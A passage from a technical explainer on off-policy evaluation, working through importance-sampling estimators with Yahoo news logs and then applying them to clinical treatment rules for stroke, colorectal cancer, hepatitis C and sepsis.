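Yahoo could check its estimates against live results, which is rare in off-policy evaluation. One test used a policy that was already serving live visitors. It highlighted the article with the highest estimated click-through rate, and those estimates were updated every five minutes. The team took the policy's choices from 1 to 10 November 2009 and replayed them on about 40 million visits to the random bucket from the same days. The replay estimates were very close to the live click-through rates, both for individual articles and for the whole policy on each day.

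Live visitors saw the same winning article repeatedly, while visitors in the random bucket usually saw a different one each time. The team corrected the comparison by counting consecutive views of the same article by one person as a single visit.

A harder test involved three learning policies. One estimated each article's popularity among all visitors, one did so separately for 18 groups defined by age and gender, and one fitted a regression on each visitor's characteristics. Yahoo applied business rules to its live traffic that were not recorded in the log, such as showing an article during a certain time window. The team therefore divided the replay estimate by the live result for each policy on each day. If the rules affected all policies equally, the policies would have the same ratio each day, and plotting one policy's ratios against another's would give a line with a slope of 1.

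The slope was 1.019 for the all-visitors and age-and-gender policies over 16 days in 2009, and 1.113 for the all-visitors and regression policies over 18 days in 2010. Li and colleagues conclude that replay compares policies reliably even when such rules apply. That seems right for large differences, but if the 2010 line passes through the origin, replay was biased toward one policy over the other by about 11%.

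An error of that size would matter for the first result obtained with replay. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) tested an algorithm called LinUCB in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*. LinUCB predicts clicks from a visitor's features and raises the scores of articles whose appeal is still uncertain. On about 36 million random visits from one week in May 2009, it got 12.5% more clicks than a standard algorithm that ignored the visitor's features.

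### Weighting the records

Replay in its simple form needs a log in which every action was equally likely. Importance sampling works with any known probabilities, provided there is overlap. Write μ(a | x) for the probability of action a under the behaviour policy and π(a | x) for its probability under the target policy. Each record gets the importance weight

w = π(a | x) / μ(a | x)

and the estimate is the average weighted reward:

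V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ

To see why this is unbiased, take visitors with the same context x. The behaviour policy chooses each action with probability μ(a | x), so the expected weighted reward is

E[w · r | x] = Σₐ μ(a | x) · (π(a | x) / μ(a | x)) · E[Y(a) | x] = Σₐ π(a | x) · E[Y(a) | x]

Averaging over visitors gives V(π). The calculation uses all three conditions. Consistency lets Y(a) stand for the recorded reward. If there is no unmeasured confounding, visitors who saw article a have the same average Y(a) as others with the same x. Overlap ensures that μ(a | x) is never zero for an action that the target policy may take.

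Suppose a log of 1,000 visits comes from a system that showed article B with probability 0.2 and article A otherwise. B appeared 200 times and got 20 clicks. A appeared 800 times and got 40 clicks. For the policy "always show B", each B record has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each A record has a weight of 0. The estimated click rate is 5 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.10.

The variance of the estimate is

Var(V̂) = (1/n) · ( E[w² r²] − V(π)² )

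In the example, the variance is (25 × 0.02 − 0.01) / 1,000 = 0.00049, which gives a standard error of 0.022. Showing B to 1,000 live visitors would have given a standard error of 0.009.

The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of records:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

For "always show B", the effective sample size is 1,000² / (200 × 25) = 200, the number of times B appeared. A target policy closer to the behaviour policy has a larger effective sample size. If the new policy chooses between A and B by a fair coin toss, the weights are 2.5 for B and 0.625 for A, and the effective sample size is 640.

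If the system had shown B with probability 0.01, each B record would have a weight of 100, so one extra click would raise the estimate by 100 / 1,000 = 0.1. If B's true click-through rate is also 0.10, about 37% of such logs would contain no click on B and give an estimate of 0. Another 37% would contain one click and give 0.1, and the rest would give 0.2 or more. The estimate is right on average, but its standard error is 0.10. Reducing it to 0.022 again would take about 20,000 visits. When a policy makes a series of decisions, the weights multiply and the problem gets much worse.

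### Clipping the weights

The simplest remedy is to cap the weights at some number M:

V̂_clip = (1/n) Σᵢ min(wᵢ, M) · rᵢ

Capping the weights at M reduces variance but adds bias, as Taufiq (2025) explains in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*. In the example where B had a probability of 0.01, setting M = 20 lowers the standard error from 0.10 to 0.02, but it also lowers the expected estimate from 0.10 to 0.02. When rewards cannot be negative, the bias is always downward, and it is largest for policies that rely on rare actions. "Always show A" has weights close to 1, so it would keep its estimate of about 0.05 and look better than "always show B", which gets twice as many clicks.

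### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Weighted importance sampling, also called self-normalised importance sampling, replaces the number of records with the sum of the weights:

V̂_SN = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

In the original log the weights sum to 1,000, so this doesn't change the estimate. But if B had happened to be shown 220 times, with 22 clicks, the plain estimate would be 0.11, because B appeared more often than expected. The weighted estimate would still be 0.10, which is B's click-through rate in the log.

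The plain estimate also depends on how the analyst scores the outcomes. Suppose the analyst subtracts 1 from every reward, so that a click earns 0 and a visit without a click earns −1. With 198 unclicked views of B, the plain estimate becomes −5 × 198 / 1,000 = −0.99, which implies a click-through rate of 0.01 instead of 0.11. The weighted estimate implies a rate of 0.10 under either scoring. It also always lies between the smallest and largest rewards in the log, whereas a plain estimate of a click-through rate can exceed 1.

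Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces a bias because the sum is random, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Replay on a log of fixed length is an instance of this method. Each match gets a weight of K and every other visit gets a weight of 0, so the estimate is the number of clicks on matches divided by the number of matches.

### Subtracting a baseline

Changing the scoring from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1 amounts to subtracting a baseline β = 1 from every reward and adding it back at the end. Any other number would do:

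V̂_β = β + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ − β)

Because the weights have an expected value of 1, this estimate is unbiased for any β fixed in advance. For the log with 220 views of B, the estimate is 0.11 with β = 0, 0.01 with β = 1 and 0.10 with β = 0.1. Statisticians call the subtracted term an additive control variate.

Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that with enough data the best baseline is at least as accurate as weighted importance sampling. They first show that weighted importance sampling behaves almost exactly like a baseline estimate with β = V(π). If L is the error of that baseline estimate and W̄ the average weight, the two estimates differ by L(1 − W̄)/W̄. Both L and 1 − W̄ shrink like 1/√n, so their product shrinks like 1/n and soon becomes negligible beside the error itself. But V(π) is usually not the best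 baseline. The variance is lowest at

β* = Cov(w, wr) / Var(w)

and the variance of weighted importance sampling exceeds this minimum by Var(w) · (V(π) − β*)² / n.

The proof assumes independent records, bounded rewards, bounded weights and correct behaviour probabilities. In practice analysts must estimate β* from the data, which brings back a bias of order 1/n, the same order as in weighted importance sampling. They can remove this bias by estimating β* on one part of the data and the policy's value on the rest. Jeunen and Gupta still consider weighted importance sampling a convenient default for very small samples.

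The gain ranges from zero to large. For "always show B", β* equals V(π), so the methods perform equally well. For the coin-toss policy, with click-through rates of 5% for A and 10% for B, the best baseline lowers the variance by less than 1%. If the rates were 10% and 90%, it would lower the variance by 64%. The choice of method would make little difference to a news site with rare clicks, but it could matter a lot when actions differ widely in their results.

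### Adding an outcome model

A baseline is a crude prediction, the same for every visitor and every article. The doubly robust estimator replaces it with a model q̂(x, a) that predicts the reward of each action in each context:

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · q̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ · (rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The first term is the model's prediction for the target policy. The second uses the weighted records to correct the model's errors. In the example, suppose the model predicts a click-through rate of 0.08 for B. That implies 16 clicks from the 200 views of B, but there were 20, so the correction is 5 × 4 / 1,000 = 0.02 and the estimate is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10.

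The double protection follows from a short calculation. Let q(x, a) be the true expected reward, and let μ̂ be the behaviour probabilities that the analyst uses, which may be wrong. For a given x, the expected error of the estimate is

Σₐ π(a | x) · ( μ(a | x)/μ̂(a | x) − 1 ) · ( q(x, a) − q̂(x, a) )

Each term is the error in the weights multiplied by the error in the model, so it is zero if either error is zero, and smaller than either if both are small. Suppose the analyst believes that the system showed B with probability 0.25 when the truth is 0.2, and the model predicts 0.08 when the truth is 0.10. The model alone gives 0.08, and importance sampling alone gives 0.2/0.25 × 0.10 = 0.08. The doubly robust estimate is 0.096 on average.

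At Yahoo the probabilities were known, so the outcome model could only reduce the variance, and even a perfect model may not reduce it much. When B has a probability of 0.01, a model that predicts exactly 0.10 lowers the standard error only from 0.100 to 0.095, because the remaining noise comes from the clicks and the estimator still multiplies that noise by 100. Taufiq describes this as a general weakness of doubly robust estimation when policies differ greatly. Some analysts use only the outcome model wherever the weights are large, but the estimate then depends on the model where there is the least data.

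### Normalising among similar cases

Hospitals have to estimate the behaviour policy, and their estimates may be wrong. Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, propose an estimator meant to cope better with such errors. It divides each weight by the average weight among records with similar contexts:

V̂_kernel = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ wᵢ / w̄(xᵢ), where w̄(xᵢ) = Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) wⱼ / Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

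The kernel k measures how similar two records are, and a setting called the bandwidth determines how different they can be and still count as similar. If the behaviour probabilities are right, the weights should average 1 among similar records too, so any departure from 1 reflects chance or an error in those probabilities.

The kidney stone data show why this can help. With stone size as the only context, the calculation divides by the average weight separately for small and large stones. For "open surgery for everybody", this gives the adjusted success rate of 83.3%. If the analyst's probability of open surgery for large stones is wrong, the weights of all open-surgery patients in that group are off by the same factor, and the division cancels it.

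With continuous contexts, the estimate depends heavily on the bandwidth. If the bandwidth is very large, every record counts as similar and the method becomes weighted importance sampling. If it is close to zero, each record is similar only to itself, every weight is divided by itself, and the estimate is the average reward in the log. The method therefore tends to rate the new policy about as good as the old one. Spear and colleagues choose the bandwidth that best predicts the weights, and acknowledge that predicting the weights well is not the same as estimating the value well. Their proof of consistency requires correct behaviour probabilities and weights above zero, so it does not cover a policy such as "always show B".

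They tested the method on ten datasets built from classification problems, in which choosing the correct label earned a reward. When the behaviour policy was wrong, the kernel method had a lower average error than weighted importance sampling on six of seven datasets. On heart recordings, for example, its error was 0.105, compared with 0.139 for weighted importance sampling. Plain importance sampling did far worse, with one estimate of 20.67 for a value that could not exceed 1. When the behaviour policy was known, the kernel method and weighted importance sampling were about equally accurate, and on the one dataset with continuous rewards the kernel method was worse.

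The results also showed the pull towards the old policy. In one set of handwritten-digit tests with a wrong behaviour policy, the true values of the two policies differed by 0.4 to 0.6. The kernel method's average error was 0.227, against 0.104 for weighted importance sampling. The kernel method is thus least dependable in the cases that matter most, where the new policy is much better or much worse than the old one.

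### What a released dataset must keep

All these estimators need the context that the decisions depended on, which a public dataset may not include. Yahoo described each visitor with 1,193 features, covering gender, age, location and past behaviour on its sites. To make the data manageable, Li and colleagues grouped visitors with similar tastes into five clusters. They replaced the features with six numbers, five measuring how strongly the visitor belonged to each cluster and one constant. The public release describes each visitor with only these six numbers.

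Lee and colleagues prove exactly when such a reduction is harmless. Let h be everything known about a visitor before the decision. The release merges some of these histories into the same record. The value of a policy π remains identifiable from the released data, for every possible pattern of outcomes, if and only if the weight

w(h, a) = π(a | h) / μ(a | h)

is the same for all histories within a record, for every action that π may take. If the weights are constant, the evaluator can calculate them from the release and use importance sampling as before. If they are not, two different worlds can produce identical released data and still give the policy different values.

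For example, suppose one record merges equal numbers of sports fans and film fans, and the log shows each of them article A or B with probability 0.5. In one world, sports fans click on B 20% of the time and film fans never do. In a second world, film fans click on B 20% of the time and sports fans never do. Everyone clicks on A 5% of the time in both worlds. Both worlds produce the same released data, with click-through rates of 10% for B and 5% for A. But a policy that shows B to sports fans and A to film fans has a click-through rate of 12.5% in the first world and 2.5% in the second. The released data are still enough to evaluate the policy "always show B", which has a click-through rate of 10% in both worlds.

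Lee and colleagues also measure how much damage a merger can do. For rewards between 0 and 1, the widest possible range of values for a merged record is

Ω = min over c of max over h of Σₐ μ(a | h) · | w(h, a) − cₐ |

where c assigns one common weight to each action. In the example Ω = 1, so for some patterns of clicks the released data would reveal nothing about the policy's value. With the click-through rates above, the value could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.15.

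Yahoo's random draws make the condition easy to meet because μ is the same for every visitor. The weights are then constant whenever the target policy treats visitors with the same six numbers alike. The released data can therefore be used to evaluate any policy that uses only those numbers, but not one that also uses age or location. If Yahoo had chosen the logged articles using all 1,193 features, the weights could vary within a record even for a policy that used only the six numbers.

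An evaluator can sometimes estimate the difference between two policies' values even when neither value can be estimated on its own. If both policies distinguish between sports fans and film fans in the same way, and differ only in what they show other visitors, the unknown part of their values cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other.

Adding a few well-chosen categories can also repair a release. Lee and colleagues tested this on KuaiRec, a dataset in which nearly every user's response to every video is known. They split each released record into at most 64 categories, chosen to separate users whom the target policies treated differently. The range of possible differences between two policies shrank by a median of 93%, compared with 26% to 30% when they split the records at random or by general user features. However, the publisher must know in advance which policies people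 will want to evaluate.

Finer data are not always necessary. HeartSteps, a study of an app that encourages physical activity, recorded people's steps minute by minute. A later version used a threshold of 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. When Lee and colleagues grouped the minutes into blocks of five, they could no longer tell which side of the threshold a person was on at 6% to 7% of the time points. With 30-minute blocks, the share rose to between 33% and 51%, depending on where the blocks began. When they added back one number, the step total for the previous 40 minutes, they could tell at every time point.

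## Risk scores as treatment rules: aspirin after stroke and hepatitis C

A randomised trial produces a log much like Yahoo's, except that it assigns treatments at random instead of news articles. The International Stroke Trial of the 1990s enrolled 19,435 patients with a suspected ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery). Half were randomly assigned to take 300 mg of aspirin a day for two weeks, and the other half to take none. Nguyen, Collins and colleagues (2020) report in *Counterfactual clinical prediction models could help to infer individualized treatment effects* that after six months, 62.2% of the aspirin group had died or depended on other people's help, compared with 63.5% of the control group.

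With a reward of 1 for a patient who is alive and independent at six months, "aspirin for everyone" therefore has an estimated value of 37.8% and "aspirin for no one" 36.5%. A rule that gives aspirin only to some patients is worth using if its value is higher than both.

Any score can become such a rule once someone picks a cut-off, such as "give aspirin if the model predicts a benefit". As in replay on the Yahoo log, the analyst values the rule by averaging the outcomes of patients whose random assignment matches it. If a coin toss decided the assignment, each matching patient has an importance weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and everyone else has a weight of 0, so the effective sample size is about half the trial. If the trial treats two-thirds of patients, the weights are 1.5 for matching treated patients and 3 for matching untreated ones, so the analyst needs a weighted average instead of a plain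 one.

### Chemotherapy for some, for everyone or for no one

In *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials*, Vickers, Kattan and Sargent (2007) proposed using these matches to value prediction models. Their main example uses pooled data from seven trials of chemotherapy after surgery for colorectal cancer. A model predicted each patient's chance of being alive and free of cancer after five years, with and without chemotherapy. The rule recommends chemotherapy if it lowers the predicted risk of recurrence or death by more than a threshold T, the smallest reduction for which the patient would accept the treatment.

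With T at 5 percentage points, the model's recommendation matched the actual treatment for 889 of the 1,474 patients who had chemotherapy and 564 of the 1,397 who had surgery alone. Of these 1,453 patients, 482 (33.2%) had a recurrence or died, compared with 32.0% of all patients who had chemotherapy and 40.7% of all who had surgery alone. Following the rule would therefore lead to slightly more recurrences and deaths than treating everyone, but it would spare 39% of patients the chemotherapy.

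Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much a patient dislikes chemotherapy. As in decision curve analysis, the threshold measures this: at T = 5%, a recurrence or death counts as 20 times as bad as the treatment. Vickers and colleagues therefore charge T for each treatment:

Net benefit = fall in event rate − share of patients treated × T

This is the policy's value compared with treating no one, when the reward is −1 for a recurrence or death and −T for chemotherapy. At T = 5%, treating everyone scores 8.64% − 5% = 3.64%, and the rule scores 7.49% − 0.612 × 5% = 4.43%. For such patients, the 0.8-point gain is equivalent to sparing 16 in every 100 from chemotherapy with no extra recurrences or deaths.

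The table gives the net benefit for four thresholds, in recurrences or deaths avoided per 1,000 patients after subtracting the cost of treatment.

| Threshold T | Treat everyone | Follow the model | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66 | 60 | 0 |
| 5% | 36 | 44 | 0 |
| 10% | −14 | 13 | 0 |
| 15% | −64 | −6 | 0 |

An analyst who compared the rule only with treating no one would recommend it to patients with a threshold of 2%. For these patients, the rule is worse than treating everyone, by the equivalent of one extra recurrence or death for every 143 patients. At a threshold of 15%, the rule is better than treating everyone but worse than treating no one. Many patients have low thresholds. In a survey of breast cancer patients that Vickers and colleagues cite, half would have accepted chemotherapy for a risk reduction of less than 5 percentage points.

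These figures probably overstate the model's advantage, because it was built and evaluated on the same pooled trials. The risk of overstatement is greater with less data. When the team built a new model from one of the seven trials and evaluated it on that same trial, its advantage at T = 10% was 28 per 1,000, compared with 13 for the pooled data.

### Does the score rank the right patients first?

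Sometimes the number of patients who can have a treatment depends on money or staff, and the score only has to put them in the right order. Yadlowsky, Fleming and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, measure how well it does this. Let Y(1) and Y(0) be a patient's outcomes with and without treatment, scored so that higher is better. For the top fraction u of the ranking, they define

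TOC(u) = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | top fraction u ] − E[ Y(1) − Y(0) ]

This "targeting operator characteristic" is the average benefit among the patients ranked highest, minus the average benefit among all patients. A rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, combines the results for every u into one number:

RATE = ∫₀¹ α(u) · TOC(u) du

With α(u) = 1, the result is the AUTOC, the area under the TOC curve, which gives the most weight to the patients ranked highest. With α(u) = u, it is the Qini coefficient, a measure from marketing. Treating the top fraction u gains u × TOC(u) over treating the same number of patients at random, and the Qini coefficient is the average of this gain over all values of u.

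In the invented cancer hospital, radiotherapy raised survival by 0.3 for fast-growing tumours and had no effect on survival for slow ones, so the average effect was 0.15. Ranking the fast tumours first gives a TOC of 0.15 for every u up to one half, then a decline to zero, and an AUTOC of about 0.10. The hospital in effect ranked patients by predicted survival, which put the slow tumours first. That ranking has an AUTOC of about −0.10, even though the predictions were accurate.

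To estimate these quantities from a trial that assigned treatment by coin toss, the analyst gives each treated patient a score of 2Y and each untreated patient a score of −2Y. The average score over a group is an unbiased estimate of the treatment's effect in that group, though a single score is not a useful estimate for one patient. The analyst subtracts the average for the whole trial from the average for the top-ranked fraction. Repeating the calculation on random halves of the data gives a confidence interval. The ranking has to come from other data.

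A RATE of zero means that the score does not pick out the patients who benefit more, perhaps because everyone benefits equally. The treatment may still be worth giving to all patients, and the same is true when the RATE is positive. If radiotherapy raised survival by 0.3 for fast tumours and 0.1 for slow ones, a score that ranked fast tumours first would have a positive RATE, but treating everyone would save the most lives.

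Yadlowsky and colleagues tested five rankings for blood pressure treatment. The 2017 American guidelines already used a risk score as a rule for people with mildly raised blood pressure, recommending drugs only if their estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was at least 10%. The data came from two trials, SPRINT (9,361 participants) and ACCORD-BP (4,733), which compared a systolic target below 120 with one below 140. The rankings came from two established risk scores, a newly fitted risk model and two models of the treatment's effect. The team fitted each new model on one trial and tested it on the other.

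All ten confidence intervals for the AUTOC included zero, with p-values from 0.13 to 0.83. The trials therefore provide no good evidence that any ranking identifies the people who gain most from intensive treatment, though even trials of this size can miss moderate differences. The same method did detect useful rankings in a test on online advertising with 320,000 users. Ranking users by the predicted effect of an advertisement on their visits to a website gave an AUTOC of 0.0171, compared with 0.0136 for ranking them by their probability of visiting without the advertisement.

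### Choosing who gets aspirin

Nguyen and colleagues derived an aspirin rule from the International Stroke Trial. They fitted one logistic regression to the aspirin group and another to the control group, each with 23 patient characteristics. The difference between the two predictions was the patient's predicted benefit or harm. They used about two-thirds of the patients to fit the models and tested the result on patients from the remaining hospitals. Both models had an AUC of about 0.8 in the test patients, but accurate predictions of outcomes do not guarantee a good rule.

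The models predicted a benefit for 74% of patients. Among these patients in the test hospitals, aspirin lowered the risk of death or dependency by 3.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 6.1). Among the other 26%, it raised the risk by 1.6 points, but the interval ran from a reduction of 2.9 to an increase of 6.1. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that aspirin may harm a quarter of stroke patients.

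Compared with giving aspirin to no one, the rule would prevent about 0.74 × 3.3 = 2.4 deaths or cases of dependency per 100 patients. But usual practice is to give aspirin to everyone, and the rule changes treatment only for the 26%. Compared with usual practice, it would prevent about 0.26 × 1.6 = 0.4 per 100, with an interval from 0.8 more cases to 1.6 fewer. The evidence for withholding aspirin is therefore weak even before any attempt to replicate it.

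In a much harder test, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, applied 17 methods, including a pair of logistic regressions like Nguyen's, to the same trial and to the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial, which had 21,106 patients. One measure, the c-for-benefit, adapts the AUC to treatment effects. It pairs a treated patient with an untreated one who has the same predicted effect, then checks whether pairs with a larger predicted effect also had a larger observed one. On new patients from the International Stroke Trial, all 17 methods scored between 0.49 and 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. One random forest method had scored 0.97 on the patients used to fit it.

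Chen and colleagues also grouped patients by predicted effect and compared the predictions with the effects observed in each group. For 14 of the 16 methods with a result, the predictions were further from the observed effects than a single average effect for everyone. The pair of logistic regressions separated patients who benefited from patients who were harmed in the data used for fitting, but this pattern did not carry over to new patients across 1,000 repeated random splits. Models fitted to one trial also failed on the other. These results are strong evidence against relying on Nguyen's single split, but they don't prove that aspirin works equally well for everyone, since the trials may not have recorded the characteristics that matter.

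Chen and colleagues warn that following an unreliable rule can produce worse outcomes than treating everyone. If aspirin lowers everyone's risk by the same 1.3 points, withholding it from 26% of patients leads to about 3 more deaths or cases of dependency per 1,000 patients.

*Do machine learning methods lead to similar individualized treatment rules?* (2023) shows how hard it is to tell good rules from bad ones using the trial's data. It compares 22 methods, whose rules gave aspirin to anywhere from 11% to 90% of patients and usually differed on which ones, but had similar estimated values. If the effect is the same for everyone, every possible rule has a value between 36.5% and 37.8%, a range about as wide as the trial's own uncertainty. The choice could still matter, because a rule that treated only 11% of patients would lose most of aspirin's benefit, or about 12 good outcomes per 1,000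 patients.

*Leave No One Undermined* (2025) allows for possible differences between patients who seem alike by treating only a fraction of them. Its method gives extra weight to large losses among patients who get the wrong treatment. When the rule uses only age, it assigns aspirin to between 25% and 75% of patients at most ages, and to about half of those aged 75 to 85. This may limit the harm if aspirin is bad for some of them, but if aspirin helps them all equally, treating half of them loses half the benefit.

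### What a trial leaves out

The value of a rule can change with the population. SPRINT excluded people with diabetes, while ACCORD-BP enrolled only people with type 2 diabetes. Intensive blood pressure treatment lowered the risk of the main cardiovascular outcome by 25% in SPRINT and by 12% in ACCORD-BP, where the confidence interval included no effect. Doctors also adjusted the drugs differently in the two trials, which may explain part of the difference. A hospital that uses SPRINT data to estimate a rule's value therefore learns its value for people like those in SPRINT, treated as they were.

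The doctors in the stroke trial also had no risk score to consult. Doctors who already believe in aspirin might ignore advice to withhold it, and then the rule would have little effect. Measuring how often they follow the advice would require a cluster trial of the score.

### Hepatitis C treatment among US veterans

When new antiviral drugs for hepatitis C arrived, the order in which patients were treated was not randomized. The drugs can cure the infection and prevent cirrhosis, the severe scarring of the liver, but their high price led many American payers to ration them. *Reinforcement learning evaluation of treatment policies for patients with hepatitis C virus* (Oselio, Singal and colleagues, 2022) used Veterans Health Administration records to compare rules for choosing whom to treat. The cohort was 3,792 patients who entered care in 2015 or January 2016 without cirrhosis or liver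 cancer, and whose records ran to 2019.

At each visit with a recorded measurement, the decision was whether to start treatment or wait. Two of the four rules used APRI, a score for liver scarring based on an enzyme level and the platelet count:

- The stepwise rule starts treatment with a probability of 0.2 if APRI is below 1.5, 0.5 from there to 2.5, 0.8 up to 4, and 1 above that.
- The APRI regression uses the probability of cirrhosis predicted from APRI as the probability of treatment.
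- The full regression does the same with all the recorded variables, including laboratory results and sex.
- The risk-based rule uses a published model of the risk of cirrhosis within a year. It treats half of patients at a risk of 0.3%, and 88% of them at a risk of 0.5%.

These probabilities apply at every visit, so under the stepwise rule, a patient whose APRI stays below 1.5 has a 67% chance of starting treatment within five visits.

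Oselio and colleagues had to estimate the behaviour policy, and used a logistic regression of treatment on the patient's current state. For each visit up to the start of treatment, they divided the new rule's probability of the decision made by the behaviour policy's probability of it, then multiplied these ratios to get the patient's weight. Suppose doctors started treatment with a probability of 0.1 at each visit and the new rule would start it with a probability of 0.2. A patient who waited through four visits and began treatment at the fifth has a weight of (0.8/0.9)⁴ × (0.2/0.1), or about 1.25. One who went ten visits without treatment has a weight of (0.8/0.9)¹⁰, or about 0.31.

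The team applied weighted importance sampling separately to patients with the same number of visits, then combined the groups:

V̂ = Σₗ Wₗ · ( Σᵢ ρᵢ Gᵢ / Σᵢ ρᵢ )

Here Wₗ is the share of patients with l visits, the inner sums run over those patients, ρᵢ is patient i's weight and Gᵢ is the patient's discounted total of risk. Grouping patients by number of visits allows for follow-up of different lengths, but small groups are a problem. If only one patient has 37 visits, for example, that patient's weight cancels and their result counts in full under every rule.

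The table gives each rule's estimated risk (lower is better) and the average number of patients it treated when the team simulated it on the records.

| Rule | Estimated risk (90% interval) | All treated, of 3,792 | High-risk treated, of 380 | Low-risk treated, of 1,882 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise APRI | 0.028 (0.027–0.033) | 2,019 | 307 | 817 |
| APRI regression | 0.026 (0.024–0.031) | 1,914 | 316 | 672 |
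| Full regression | 0.023 (0.022–0.029) | 1,637 | 311 | 476 |
| Risk-based | 0.016 (0.016–0.019) | 1,844 | 346 | 361 |

The risk-based rule appears to perform much better. It treats slightly fewer patients than the APRI regression but more of those at high risk. Oselio and colleagues conclude that a health system with a good risk model could use such a rule to lower overall risk and save money.

However, the outcome in this comparison was the one-year risk of cirrhosis that the published model calculated at each visit, summed over time with discounting, rather than cirrhosis itself. A result of 0.016 therefore does not mean that 1.6% of patients would develop the disease. The team used the same model to set the risk-based rule's treatment probabilities and to sort patients into high and low risk. They also chose the rule's two settings by searching for values that gave a low estimated risk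 on these records. This gave the risk-based rule an advantage over the other rules.

A rule based on this score treats the patients with the highest scores, almost by construction. Treatment then lowers the score, partly because the model takes account of whether the patient has been cured. The median score was 0.0022 at visits without treatment and 0.0007 at visits with it. If the model underestimated the danger for some group, such as heavy drinkers, the rule would leave many of them untreated, and the evaluation would count them as low-risk patients who could safely wait. The study supports the conclusion that the rule directs treatment well if the model predicts cirrhosis correctly. To find out whether the rule prevents cirrhosis, the team would have to use recorded diagnoses as the outcome and test the rule on patients whose data were not used to tune it.

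The choice of patients also biases the results towards treatment. The team excluded 397 people whom the new drugs had not cured and 138 who needed more than one course, but doctors cannot identify these people when deciding whom to treat. None of the four rules treated everyone at the first visit, the obvious alternative once the drugs are affordable. Unmeasured confounding is also possible. Some payers restricted the drugs to patients who abstained from alcohol, and the model of doctors' decisions did not include alcohol use. If drinking influenced treatment at the Veterans Health Administration, the weights are wrong.

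Gutman and colleagues set out a more cautious way to build a treatment rule from records. They limit the rule to one decision at a well-defined moment and to information available by then, which would rule out selecting patients by whether the drug later cured them. The rule also leaves the decision to the doctor when the plausible range for a patient's treatment effect, after allowing for an assumed amount of hidden confounding, includes both benefit and harm. They applied this method to patients in hospital with heart failure who develop acute kidney injury. Doctors must decide how much diuretic to give these patients, because removing excess fluid may leave the kidneys with too little blood. Their estimates suggest that the learned rules would improve on current practice, provided hidden confounding is not too strong.

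## The AI Clinician for sepsis and the variance of importance weights over time

Doctors treating sepsis in intensive care adjust fluids and vasopressors for days, and each dose depends on how the patient responded to the last, whereas in heart failure with kidney injury there is one clear moment to choose a dose. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to derive a policy for the whole series of decisions. They called it the AI Clinician and estimated, from past records alone, that it would do much better than the doctors had.

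### How the AI Clinician works

The team built the policy from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from Boston. They divided each record into four-hour steps covering up to 72 hours around the estimated onset of sepsis, so a trajectory had at most 18 steps. Each step had 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, earlier illnesses and drug doses. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar values, and each group served as one patient state.

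Each action combined a dose of fluid with a dose of vasopressor. The team used five levels of fluid per four hours (none, up to 50 ml, 50–180 ml, 180–530 ml and more than 530 ml) and five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 combinations. The reward at the end was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not.

The team used the records to estimate how likely each action was to move a patient from one state to another, leaving out actions that doctors had rarely taken. They then found the best policy for this model by policy iteration. This method starts with any policy, calculates the value of each action in each state assuming all later decisions follow that policy, switches every state to its best action, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

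Clustering gives different states depending on its random starting point, so the team built 500 versions, each from 80% of the Boston patients. They estimated each version's value on the other 20% by weighted importance sampling, and bootstrapped a confidence interval by recalculating the estimate on many random resamples of the patients. They kept the version with the highest lower confidence limit and tested it on eRI, a separate database with 79,073 admissions to 128 American hospitals. eRI did not record deaths after discharge, so the outcome there was survival to discharge.

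On eRI, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Komorowski's team concluded that the AI Clinician's treatments were reliably better on average. They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its advice. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time.

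The AI Clinician's estimated value of 84.5 is hard to believe. In eRI, 16.4% of patients died in hospital, so without discounting the doctors' value would be 83.6 − 16.4 = 67.2. Their estimated value of 56.9 is 85% of that, presumably because of discounting. If discounting reduced the AI Clinician's value in the same proportion, 84.5 would mean that almost nobody died, which better doses of two drugs are unlikely to achieve.

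### The weight of a whole trajectory

Weighted importance sampling for a series of decisions needs one weight for each patient's trajectory. Write s for a state, a for an action, and P for the probability that a patient moves from one state to the next. Under the target policy π, the probability of a trajectory with T steps is

p(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(a_T | s_T)

Under the behaviour policy μ, the expression is the same with μ in place of π. When we divide one by the other, the starting probability p and all the transition probabilities P cancel, which leaves

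w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

The analyst therefore needs to know only how often each policy would have chosen the recorded doses, not how sepsis progresses. The cancellation requires that a patient in a given state respond to a dose the same way whoever chose it. This fails if doctors gave more vasopressor to patients who looked worse in a way that the state omits.

Trajectory importance sampling averages wG over the patients, where G is the patient's discounted total reward. This includes more ratios than necessary, because a decision at step five cannot affect a reward at step two. Per-decision importance sampling therefore weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point:

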